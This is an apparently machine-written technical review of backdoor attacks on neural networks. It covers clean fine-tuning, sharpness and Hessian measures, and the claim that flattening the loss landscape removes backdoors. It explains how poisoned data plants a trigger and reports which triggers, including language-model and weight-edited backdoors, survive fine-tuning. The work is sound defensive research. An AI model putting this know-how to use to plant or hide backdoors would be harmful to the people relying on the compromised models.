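# Sharp minima and backdoors in neural networks: the evidence that flattening the loss landscape removes them

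## Backdoors, clean fine-tuning and the loss landscape

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a neural network give an output an attacker chose whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. On other inputs the network behaves as its owner expects. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the danger for people who have a cloud provider train their model or who download a trained one, since a backdoored network passes an accuracy check on held-out data. The paper's street-sign classifier mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note, but lost less than 1% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

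Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues argue in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) that training on poisoned data ends in a "sharper" minimum than training on clean data, and that moving the network to a smoother minimum removes the backdoor. Judging either idea requires knowing how a backdoor gets into the weights, what a defender has to work with, and which loss the word "sharper" refers to.

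### Planting a backdoor with poisoned data

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. Suppose an attacker pastes the same small patch, called the trigger, onto 5,000 of the training images and changes all their labels to "airplane". The poison rate, the share of training examples that carry the trigger, is then 10%. Training proceeds as usual, with the optimizer adjusting the weights to reduce the average error over all 50,000 images. On the 45,000 untouched images, this means learning to tell frogs from trucks. On the patched images, the rest of the picture is little help because frogs, trucks and ships are all labeled "airplane", but the network can match the labels by responding to the patch they share.

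Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a model fine-tuned on a small set of poisoned examples may fail to learn the backdoor, but that mixing the same examples with clean ones of the same task and format can produce a reliable backdoor. They explain this with a toy model in which poisoned examples alone leave it ambiguous which feature the odd behaviour depends on, and clean examples remove the ambiguity.

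Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, ran the patch attack at a 10% poison rate and obtained a clean accuracy of 91.82% and an ASR of 93.79%. They excluded test images already in the target class from the ASR, because classifying an airplane as an airplane doesn't show that the attack worked.

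In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) compared each network that had the patch backdoor with a twin trained with the same recipe and random seed but at most ten poisoned images. The backdoored networks were about two percentage points less accurate on clean images. A user without a twin for comparison would probably accept a clean accuracy of 91.82%.

The same two measures, ASR and clean accuracy, also apply to text models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines a small language model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The poisoned training examples begin with a short fixed phrase and show the model agreeing with the user. ASR is the share of prompts with the phrase on which the model adopts the wrong suggestion. For a working backdoor, it comes close to 100%, while clean accuracy stays at about 88%.

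### What the defender has

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defence and classed nearly 60% of the methods as post-training, meaning that the defender receives a finished model and had no part in making it. In the purification experiments discussed here, the defender can read and change every weight and has a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples. Karim and colleagues put its usual size at 0.1% to 10% of the training set; Zhu and colleagues mostly used 5%, which for CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images. The defender does not know the trigger or the target class, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor. Purification means changing the model under these conditions to lower its ASR while preserving its clean accuracy.

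Abad and colleagues doubt that it is always fair to assume a clean dataset is available, since people who download a public model often have no access to its training data. They also found that CIFAR-10 and the BadNets patch dominate the evaluations. Much of the evidence on purification therefore comes from tiny images with a visible trigger.

### Three losses over one weight space

ResNet-18, an image classifier that recurs in these experiments, has about 11 million weights. Each setting of those weights is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. The loss at a point is the network's average error on a given dataset. Plotting the loss as height above weight space gives the loss landscape, and training moves downhill across it. A minimum is a point from which no small step leads lower, and a basin is a connected region where the loss stays low. When the weights move a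 little, the loss rises faster around a sharp minimum than around a flat one.

The height at each point depends on which data go into the average, so a backdoored network has at least three landscapes over the same weights:

- The clean loss is the average error on ordinary inputs with their correct labels.
- The backdoor loss is the average error on triggered inputs, counted against the attacker's label. It is low when the backdoor works.
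- The mixed loss is the average over the poisoned training set, which contains both. At poison rate p it equals (1 − p) × clean loss + p × backdoor loss, so in the CIFAR-10 case nine tenths of it is clean loss.

Training on the poisoned set lowers the mixed loss. The defender can estimate only the clean loss, from a small sample. Computing the backdoor loss requires adding the trigger to an input and comparing the output with the attacker's label, but the defender has neither the trigger nor the label. The defender can't compute the mixed loss either, because it includes the backdoor loss.

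Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can compute all three losses, and their papers do not always distinguish them. Karim and colleagues write that a backdoored model reaches a sharper minimum with respect to the clean distribution, but they compute their loss on the training samples, which for a backdoored model would normally include the poisoned ones. A minimum can be sharp in the mixed loss and flat in the clean loss. A defender also could not have computed the curvature of the mixed loss.

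### Why clean fine-tuning is an uncertain remedy

The obvious thing to do with a small clean dataset is to go on training on it. The trouble is that nothing in the clean loss penalizes the backdoor. A short bound in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), a paper on classifiers of molecules, makes the point exactly. Take a clean classifier and build a second one that outputs the target class when the trigger is present and otherwise copies the first. Then

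clean error of the backdoored classifier ≤ clean error of the original + probability that a clean example contains the trigger and belongs to another class.

If the trigger never occurs in clean data, the last term is zero and the backdoor does not add to the clean loss. Two networks that differ only on triggered inputs then have the same clean loss. Fine-tuning lowers the clean loss, so any change it makes to the backdoor is a side effect.

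Fine-tuning on clean data may also move the weights very little. The backdoored network already fits ordinary images well, so the gradient of the clean loss, which sets the size and direction of each update, is small. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a network with the Blended backdoor, whose trigger is a whole second image mixed into the input. They fine-tuned the network for 100 epochs (passes through the clean data). The gradients in the last convolutional layer were tiny at the start, and they were no larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor than for the rest. Most weights in that layer barely changed, and the attack success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%.

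Other triggers fared very differently under the same treatment. All the figures below are from Zhu and colleagues, for CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data.

| Attack | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 93.79% | 1.70% | 90.29% |
| WaNet | slight warping of the image | 98.90% | 1.26% | 93.14% |
| Input-aware | pattern that varies with the image | 98.35% | 65.85% | 93.00% |
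| Blended | second image mixed in | 97.71% | 82.22% | 92.48% |
| LF | smooth low-frequency pattern | 99.06% | 93.89% | 92.37% |

Clean accuracy stays above 90% throughout, so the defender cannot use it to tell which of these networks is now safe. Fine-tuning on more clean data does not always lower the ASR. Against another attack, Trojan, fine-tuning left an ASR of 35.50% with 5% clean data and 99.61% with 10%.

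Even for an easy backdoor such as the BadNets patch, the success of fine-tuning depends on the set-up. Xu and colleagues counted a backdoor as cleared when the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 5% or less. Fine-tuning cleared the BadNets patch in all 11 runs on BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for attacks and defences, but in only 1 of 8 runs on their own set-up, which used a slightly different network and half the poison rate. Success against BadNets in one configuration is therefore weak evidence for a defence.

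Whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor seems to depend on how far it moves the weights. *When the World Lies* (2026) tests backdoors in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond and can be used to train a controller. After clean fine-tuning at a low learning rate (small steps), the controller scored 952 without the trigger and 17 with it, so the backdoor was intact. With steps thirty times larger, the scores were 648 and 670, so the trigger no longer lowered the score. But the same large steps cut the score of a world model that had never had a backdoor from 957 to 156.

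A backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues built backdoors by altering a finished classifier's weights directly, without poisoned data, and then fine-tuned the classifier on about 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. After 20 epochs, ASR was still above 99% in a small convolutional network and a vision transformer, while in ResNet-18 it had fallen from 93.5% to 40.3%. The attack had lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 80.2% to 74.1%, but a single epoch of fine-tuning brought it back to 79.1%, so an owner who checked only clean accuracy would think the repair had worked.

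The test was mild, however, because Choudhary and colleagues retuned only the fully connected layers, the last part of the network, which turn image features into a class. The backdoor was in these layers, but fine-tuning the whole network might have weakened it more. The outcome also varied by dataset. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images, the convolutional network's attack success rate dropped from 75.0% to 4.9%.

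Clean fine-tuning also works unevenly on speech models. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a particular person's voice. Clean fine-tuning left an attack success rate of at most 2.3% in the speech recognizer Whisper-medium, but in a system built on the language model Qwen2.5-3B it lowered the average rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

### Where the interest in flat minima came from

Even if the value of the clean loss doesn't reveal a backdoor, the shape of the loss might. Researchers borrowed this idea from the study of generalization, which is how well a network does on data it was not trained on. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They argued from description length that weights at a flat minimum can be specified with far fewer digits than weights at a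 sharp one. A flat minimum therefore takes fewer bits to describe and corresponds to a simpler network, which should generalize better.

Two decades later Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used the idea to explain why networks that see a large batch of examples at each update often do worse on new data than networks trained on small batches, though both fit the training data. On CIFAR-10 a shallow convolutional network reached 80.04% test accuracy with small batches and 77.26% with large ones. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in training loss within a small box around the solution, and it was 29 with small batches and 707 with large ones. They suggested that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp basins until they settle in a flat one.

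The link between flatness and generalization has since looked weaker. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that common ways of improving a network often lead to sharper minima, which can coincide with better generalization. The methods tested included sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer designed to find flat minima.

Even if flat minima generalize better, that alone is no reason to expect them to lack backdoors, because a backdoor can also generalize. One with an attack success rate (ASR) of 94% on test images works on images the network has never seen.

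### Two claims to keep apart

Karim and colleagues make two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that backdoored models sit in sharper minima than clean ones because they have to fit two kinds of data at once. This can be tested by training matched networks with and without the poisoned data and measuring the same specified loss around each.

The second claim is that flattening itself removes the backdoor, and a fall in ASR after flattening is not enough to establish this. Sharpness might accompany a backdoor without sustaining it, in which case a flatter network could keep the backdoor. Or a flattening method might work only because it moves the weights far from where they started, as the large steps did in the world-model experiment, in which case some other move of the same length would work equally well.

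## How the sharpness of a minimum is measured and drawn

Researchers use several measures of sharpness to test whether backdoored networks sit in sharper minima than clean ones, and these measures can rank the same two networks differently. Each measure also depends on whether the loss is computed on clean examples, backdoor examples or a mix of both.

### Curvature and the Hessian

If a network had a single weight, its loss would be a curve, and the sharpness of a minimum would be the curve's second derivative there, h. Moving the weight a small distance d from the minimum would raise the loss by about hd²/2. A network with N weights has a second derivative for every pair of weights, and the Hessian is the N × N matrix of these derivatives. The entry for weights i and j is how fast the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes.

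The Hessian has N perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest curvature in any direction. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of all the eigenvalues. The spectral density is the distribution of the eigenvalues, in effect a histogram of the curvatures. A trace of 100 may come from one direction with curvature 100 or from 10,000 directions with curvature 0.01, so the trace alone can't distinguish a minimum that curves sharply in a few directions from one that curves slightly in many.

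### A backdoor in two weights

Suppose a network has only two weights. The first, a, matters for ordinary inputs, and the second, b, carries the backdoor:

clean loss = a²/2 + 0.01b²/2

backdoor loss = 100(b − 1)²/2

With 10% of the data poisoned, the mixed loss is 0.9 × clean loss + 0.1 × backdoor loss. Its slope along b is 0.009b + 10(b − 1), which is zero at b = 0.9991, so training ends almost exactly at (0, 1). The backdoor works there, and the clean loss is only 0.005. The clean, backdoor and mixed losses have very different curvatures at that point.

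| Loss | Curvature along a | Curvature along b | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Backdoor | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed | 0.9 | 10.01 | 10.01 | 10.91 |

This backdoor is fragile, because moving b by 0.5 raises the backdoor loss by 100 × 0.5²/2 = 12.5. But clean fine-tuning hardly moves b, because the gradient of the clean loss along b is only 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes b by 0.001, and it takes about 690 steps to bring b down to 0.5.

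The clean curvature also doesn't reveal the backdoor, because a network trained only on clean data would move toward (0, 0), where the clean Hessian is exactly the same as at (0, 1). A researcher who compared the mixed loss of the backdoored network with the clean loss of the clean network would report a largest eigenvalue ten times higher for the backdoored one. That ratio depends on the poison rate. At 1% instead of 10%, the mixed curvature along b would be about 1.01, barely more than the 0.99 along a.

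The example keeps the two tasks in separate weights. In a real network, many weights are used for both, so a backdoor may affect the curvature of the loss on clean data, but we can only find out whether it does by measuring.

### Estimating curvature without the matrix

ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, so its Hessian has about 120 trillion entries and would fill some 480 terabytes at four bytes per entry. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) presented software that never builds this matrix and needs only its product with a chosen vector v. The software computes the gradient of the loss, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the resulting number with respect to the weights. This gives Hv, the product of the Hessian and v, and takes about as much computation as one ordinary gradient.

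Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each multiplication scales the part of the vector along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the direction with the largest absolute eigenvalue soon dominates. With the clean Hessian of the two-weight example, the vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.01) and then (1, 0.0001), so it soon lies almost entirely along a, and the stretch factor approaches the largest eigenvalue, 1.

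Hutchinson's estimator estimates the trace of the Hessian H. It fills a vector v with random entries of +1 and −1 and computes vᵀHv, the dot product of v with Hv. This is a sum in which each diagonal entry of H is multiplied by (±1)² = 1 and each off-diagonal entry is multiplied by the product of two independent signs, which averages to zero. The average of vᵀHv over many random vectors therefore approaches the trace.

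Yao and colleagues estimate the spectral density with the Lanczos method. This method also multiplies a random starting vector by the Hessian repeatedly, but it condenses the results into a small matrix with one row per step. The eigenvalues of the small matrix approximate the positions of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors determine the weight of each position. The software blurs each position into a narrow bell curve and averages over several random starts.

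### The largest rise within a radius

The Hessian describes the loss only very close to the current weights. Neighbourhood sharpness covers a stated distance ρ. It is the largest rise in the loss that any change to the weights of length ρ or less can produce:

neighbourhood sharpness = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w)

Here L is the loss, w the current weights and ε the change to them. The box measure of Keskar and colleagues is related to this one. Finding the maximum is itself an optimization problem, usually solved by taking steps from w that increase the loss while staying within the radius. Sharpness-aware minimization takes only one such step.

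The two approaches agree at a minimum when ρ is small. In the ordinary case, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives the worst rise as about ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue, and the average rise under random changes of standard deviation ρ per weight as about ρ²/2 times the trace. In the two-weight example, a radius of 0.1 gives a worst rise of about 0.005 on the clean loss, 0.05 on the mixed loss and 0.5 on the backdoor loss.

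Away from a minimum, the slope adds ρ times the length of the gradient to the neighbourhood sharpness, and this term dominates when ρ is small. This can affect backdoored networks because they were trained to a minimum of the mixed loss, which may not be a minimum of the clean loss. At (0, 1), the clean gradient has length 0.01, so the slope contributes more than the curvature to the clean neighbourhood sharpness for any radius below 0.02.

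### Slices along random directions

Researchers can't draw a loss landscape over 11 million dimensions, so they plot the loss L on a line or plane through the trained weights w. For a plane, they choose two random directions, δ and η, and plot L(w + αδ + βη) for a grid of values of α and β.

The scale of the directions matters because a step of length one changes a network with small weights far more than one with large weights. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) proposed filter normalization to correct for this. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a layer, or one neuron in a fully connected layer. They rescale each filter in the random direction to the length of the matching filter in the network, so that α = 0.1 changes every filter by a tenth of its length. With this correction, the minima that looked flatter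 in their plots had lower test error. However, *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that the loss still explodes in plots of some networks, because normalizing the weights does not stop the outputs of the layers from growing.

A two-dimensional slice leaves out nearly all of the loss landscape. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, proved that the expected curvature in a random slice is proportional to the mean curvature, which is the trace of the Hessian divided by the number of weights. Suppose one direction in ResNet-18 has curvature 100 and the rest are flat. The expected curvature along a random direction of length one is then 100 divided by the network's 11 million weights, or about 0.00001. A backdoor that depended on the curved direction would not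 show up in a plot along random directions.

Random slices can also make a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, look like a minimum. Böttcher and Wheeler plotted a saddle with 100 more rising directions than falling ones, and it looked like a minimum in the random slice. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) repeated such a test with 10,000 random slices, and only about 0.5% showed a saddle. Li and colleagues had warned that a bowl-shaped slice shows only that upward curvature outweighs downward curvature on average. They compared the largest and smallest eigenvalues across their plots and found little downward curvature in the regions that looked like bowls.

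Böttcher and Wheeler recommend plotting along eigenvectors of the Hessian instead, as Yao and colleagues also do. For a backdoor, the choice of Hessian matters. In the two-weight example, the top eigenvector of the clean Hessian points along a, so a plot along it does not show the backdoor. The mixed or backdoor Hessian would give b, but computing either requires the trigger.

### Straight lines between two networks

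Linear interpolation evaluates the loss along the straight line between the weights w and w′ of two networks with the same architecture, at the points (1 − α)w + αw′ as α goes from 0 to 1. A rise in the loss along the way is called a barrier. For example, w can be the weights of a backdoored network and w′ its weights after purification.

In the two-weight example, moving along the line from (0, 1) to (0, 0) lowers the clean loss smoothly from 0.005 to 0 but raises the backdoor loss from 0 to 50. The two networks would look almost the same on a plot of the clean loss alone.

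Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?*, tested how much the shape of such a line reveals about test accuracy. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under many conditions and interpolated from the initial weights to the trained ones. They did this for the whole network and also for one block of layers at a time, keeping the rest at their trained values. Some blocks had barriers even though the loss of the whole network stayed level until close to the trained weights. Less training data gave lower barriers or none but worse test accuracy, while deeper networks had higher barriers in some blocks and better accuracy. They concluded that the shape is not a reliable guide to accuracy.

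Two networks may lie in the same basin even when there is a loss barrier on the straight line between them. Vlaar and Frankle cite earlier work that joined separately trained networks by curved paths on which the loss stayed low.

Interpolation can even reverse which of two minima looks sharper. Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and of 8,192 images and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they added weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, the large-batch solution looked flatter, although small batches still gave better test accuracy. Small batches mean more updates per epoch, so weight decay had shrunk the small-batch weights more. That made the small-batch solution look sharper, because a step of fixed length is a larger fraction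 of a smaller weight.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) turned this dependence on scale into a general objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Many networks use the rectifier, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). For any positive α, max(0, αz) = α max(0, z). Multiplying the weights of one layer by α and dividing those of the next by α therefore leaves every output unchanged.

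A network with one weight in each of two layers shows the effect on curvature. Let its output be w₂ × max(0, w₁x), and let the only training example have input 1 and target 1. For positive w₁, the squared-error loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, so all pairs with w₁w₂ = 1 are minima and compute the same function. The Hessian at each of these minima has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²), so its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The largest eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1), 9.11 at (3, 1/3) and 100.01 at (10, 1/10).

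Dinh and colleagues proved that the same holds for larger rectifier networks. Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is as large as one likes, and the trace and neighbourhood sharpness can be manipulated similarly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original definition of flatness has a different flaw, which is that it counts all minima of a rectifier network with one hidden layer as equally flat. Moving along the curve of equivalent weights never changes the loss, so the connected low-loss region around each of these minima has infinite volume.

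A network can be rescaled in many ways. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes how each hidden neuron can be rescaled by its own factor. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have further symmetries, according to work cited in *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), and these also complicate measuring sharpness.

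The objection also applies to purification. Rescaling a backdoored network from (3, 1/3) to (1, 1) this way would cut its largest eigenvalue from 9.11 to 2 but leave its output the same on every input, including triggered ones, so the ASR would not change. The claim that flattening removes backdoors can therefore hold only for flattening that changes the function the network computes.

Rescaling also distorts interpolation, because it can put a loss barrier on the straight line between two networks that behave identically. The networks at (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) are one such pair. At their midpoint, (2, 2/3), w₁w₂ is 4/3 and the loss is 0.056.

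### Adaptive sharpness

The usual reply is to measure each change to a weight relative to the weight's size. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness as the largest rise in the loss over changes ε for which the scaled vector (ε₁/|w₁|, ε₂/|w₂|, …) has length at most ρ. They prove that this measure stays the same under any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. In the two-layer example, changing the weights by fractions u₁ and u₂ turns the product w₁w₂ into (1 + u₁)(1 + u₂) whether the network started at (1, 1) or at (3, 1/3), so the loss rises equally in both cases. Scaling by the size of whole filters also works, which gives filter normalization a theoretical basis.

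Kwon and colleagues then trained networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout rates. They ranked the networks by sharpness and by generalization gap, which is the difference between loss on new data and loss on training data. The rank correlation was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

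Andriushchenko and colleagues found that this success did not carry over to larger models. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large image dataset, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was near zero or negative. Across 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, the correlation was at most 0.04. Among ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, flatter ones did have lower test error within groups that shared the same data augmentation, but the relationship did not hold when all groups were pooled. Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate. Networks trained with larger steps were flatter, whether or not this improved their test error.

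Adaptive sharpness also doesn't correct for the scale of a network's output scores. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its scores by an ever larger constant leaves its predictions unchanged but makes it more confident, so the cross-entropy loss and its sharpness both shrink towards zero. A backdoored network could become flatter in this way without any change in its ASR. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing the scores by their spread.

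Later work has not settled the matter. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, accept that networks can generalize even when the trace or largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is arbitrarily large. For models that are not overconfident, however, they obtain good estimates of the generalization gap from a "soft rank" of the Hessian. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) defends another measure that rescaling does not affect, and cites an experiment in which networks steered away from flat solutions took much longer to generalize. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams suggest that sharpness reflects how complex the learned function is. If so, a backdoored network might be sharper simply because it has learned an extra rule.

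The result most relevant to purification is from Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They found that for some two-layer ReLU networks, some of the flattest solutions generalize badly, yet algorithms that minimize sharpness still reach solutions that generalize well. Those algorithms must do something useful besides flattening, and the same could be true of a purification method built on one of them.

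### Comparing a backdoored network with a clean one

A fair comparison requires the same loss on the same examples for both networks. In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) report that they compute the Hessian of every model on the clean training set, which would meet this condition. The 2024 paper by Karim and colleagues is less clear about which data were used. Its theorem about the smoothness of backdoored models concerns clean and poisoned samples with their ground-truth labels. Read literally, that is a fourth loss, because the mixed loss scores triggered images against the attacker's label.

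The mixed loss is a poor choice for comparing the sharpness of clean and backdoored networks, because a clean network is not at a minimum of it. In the two-weight example, the mixed loss has a slope of −10 along b at (0, 0), and a sharpness measured there would mostly reflect that slope. The clean loss is better, provided that both networks fit the clean data about equally well and the researchers report the gradient as well as the curvature.

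The backdoored and clean networks also need the same architecture and training recipe. Yao and colleagues removed batch normalization, a step that standardizes the outputs of a layer, from networks trained on CIFAR-10. In a 20-layer ResNet the largest eigenvalue fell from about 150 to 100, while in a 32-layer one the trace rose from about 2,000 to 10,000. Accuracy dropped in both. Differences in learning rate, batch size or weight decay can also shift sharpness, so both networks should be trained with the same settings. Several pairs with different random seeds are needed to measure how much sharpness varies by chance. Reporting an adaptive measure at more than one radius, alongside the Hessian measures, would show whether a difference comes only from the scale of the weights.

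Andriushchenko and colleagues compare only networks trained on identical data, and they leave out comparisons between training sets with different amounts of wrong labels. A comparison between a backdoored network and a clean one cannot fully meet this condition, because the attacker has relabelled some of the backdoored network's training images. Training a third network on the same images, with the same number of wrong labels but no trigger, could help. If it were as sharp as the backdoored network, the sharpness would come from fitting wrong labels, not from the backdoor.

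## Hessian measurements of backdoored image classifiers

The evidence that backdoored networks sit in sharper minima comes mainly from Karim and colleagues, who published measurements in 2023 and extended them in 2024. They trained PreActResNet18, a close variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with and without a backdoor, then estimated the largest eigenvalue and the trace of each network's Hessian.

### The measured values

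| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20.13 | 129.75 | 95.21% |
| BadNets | 573.8 | 6,625.8 | 92.96% |
| Blended | 715.5 | 7,598.3 | 94.11% |
| Trojan | 616.3 | 8,046.4 | 89.57% |
| Dynamic | 564.2 | 7,108.5 | 92.52% |

All four backdoors had an attack success rate of 100%. "Dynamic" is the input-aware attack. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 28 to 36 times higher in the backdoored networks than in the clean one, and its trace is 51 to 62 times higher. The 2024 paper adds networks backdoored with four more attacks, and their largest eigenvalues range from 514.1 to 717.6.

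If the figures are right, the BadNets network's loss curves more sharply than the clean network's in at least a dozen directions, rather than in a single backdoor direction as in the two-weight example. One new direction with curvature 573.8 would raise the clean network's trace only from about 130 to about 704, and the trace measured for BadNets is 6,625.8.

The numbers are rough. A plot of the Trojan network's spectrum gives the same largest eigenvalue as the table but a trace of 7,097.69, about 12% lower. That discrepancy hardly matters beside a fiftyfold gap. A bigger weakness is that the table includes only one clean network, which is also more accurate than the backdoored ones, by 5.6 percentage points for Trojan.

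Karim and colleagues also plotted the Hessian spectrum of a ResNet-34 trained on twelve ImageNet classes, before and after purification. This comparison can show how purification changes curvature. Testing whether the backdoor made the network sharper would require comparing it with a ResNet-34 trained without one.

### Curvature during training

Karim and colleagues tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalue through training for a clean network and four backdoored ones. The eigenvalues differ little early on, when none of the networks fits its data well, and diverge near the end of training. ASR and clean accuracy climb at around epoch 80 and level off after epoch 100, by which point all the backdoored networks are much sharper than the clean one.

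Curvature therefore rises with both ASR and clean accuracy, and the curves for the backdoored networks can't show which of the two it is related to. Only the contrast with the clean network suggests a link to the backdoor. A more direct test would train many networks for the same number of epochs with backdoors of different strengths and check whether curvature rises with ASR.

### Two distributions in one network

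Karim and colleagues argue that a backdoored network settles in a sharper minimum than a clean one because it has to fit two data distributions, ordinary images and triggered images, instead of one.

The idea that learning a backdoor makes the minimum sharper has some mathematical support if sharpness is measured on the mixed loss. At poison rate p, the Hessian of the mixed loss is (1 − p) times the clean Hessian plus p times the backdoor Hessian, so high curvature in the backdoor loss carries over in proportion to p. But by the same formula, if the backdoor loss is flatter than the clean loss, so is the mixed loss.

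"Two distributions" is also a loose description, because CIFAR-10 already contains ten classes of very different pictures, and data augmentation adds shifted and mirrored copies of each. In an appendix, the 2024 paper gives a narrower explanation, which attributes the instability to the wrong labels. According to the paper, if the triggered images kept their correct labels, the network would treat the trigger as one more augmentation and end up as a robust clean model.

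Their own measurements don't fit that narrower account. Two of the additional attacks, CLB and SIG, are clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so no training image has a wrong label. Yet the largest eigenvalue is 717.6 for CLB, the highest of all eight, and 514.1 for SIG. This is evidence against the suspicion that the sharpness comes only from fitting wrong labels, and it means the sharpness under these two attacks needs another explanation.

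### Which images went into the Hessian

The 2023 paper computes the Hessian on the clean training set, whereas the 2024 paper's appendix specifies training data with ground-truth labels, which in its proof includes triggered images with their original labels. Both papers report the same values for BadNets, Blended, Trojan and Dynamic, so the two descriptions seem to refer to the same measurements.

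If the images were all clean, the result would mean that a backdoor changes the shape of the loss even on data without the trigger, and a defender could measure the effect with a few clean images. If some of the images contained the trigger, the high curvature may come from the choice of labels.

The reason is in how one image contributes to the Hessian. With the usual cross-entropy loss, its contribution is

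JᵀAJ + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇²zₖ

Here zₖ is the network's score for class k, and pₖ is the probability it gives that class. The label yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. J contains the first derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, and A contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores.

When the network confidently predicts an image's label, A and every pₖ − yₖ are close to zero, so the image adds almost nothing. A backdoored network confidently classifies a frog with a trigger as an airplane. If that image is scored against the label "frog", A is again close to zero, but pₖ − yₖ is about +1 for airplane and −1 for frog. The second term therefore contributes the full curvature of the difference between those two scores. A clean network that recognizes the frog despite the trigger has no such contribution.

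In that case, the backdoored network would look sharp because its predictions are wrong according to the labels used in the measurement, and it would not be at a minimum of the measured loss. This objection does not apply to CLB and SIG, where the triggered training images are correctly labeled, so those two values are the hardest to dismiss.

Karim and colleagues also used only a single batch of 200 images for each CIFAR-10 network. At a 10% poison rate, a random batch of that size from the poisoned training set would contain about 20 triggered images. Small batches also tend to exaggerate the largest eigenvalue. Its average over many random batches is always at least as high as its value for the full dataset, because each batch has its own steepest direction. The trace does not have this bias. The bias affects clean networks too, so it is unlikely to account for the whole gap. However,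 a few badly fitted images could shift a single measurement a lot.

### A theorem about the ceiling on curvature

The 2024 paper supports the measurements with a theorem about Lipschitz constants. The gradient of a loss is L-Lipschitz in a region of weight space if moving the weights by a distance d within that region never changes the gradient by more than L × d. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is then at most L at every point in the region.

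Let L_c and L_b be the Lipschitz constants of the loss gradient on clean and triggered images, respectively. According to the theorem, L_c < L_b, and the backdoored network's overall loss is L_b-smooth, meaning its gradient is L_b-Lipschitz. Karim and colleagues infer from this that backdoored networks reach sharper minima.

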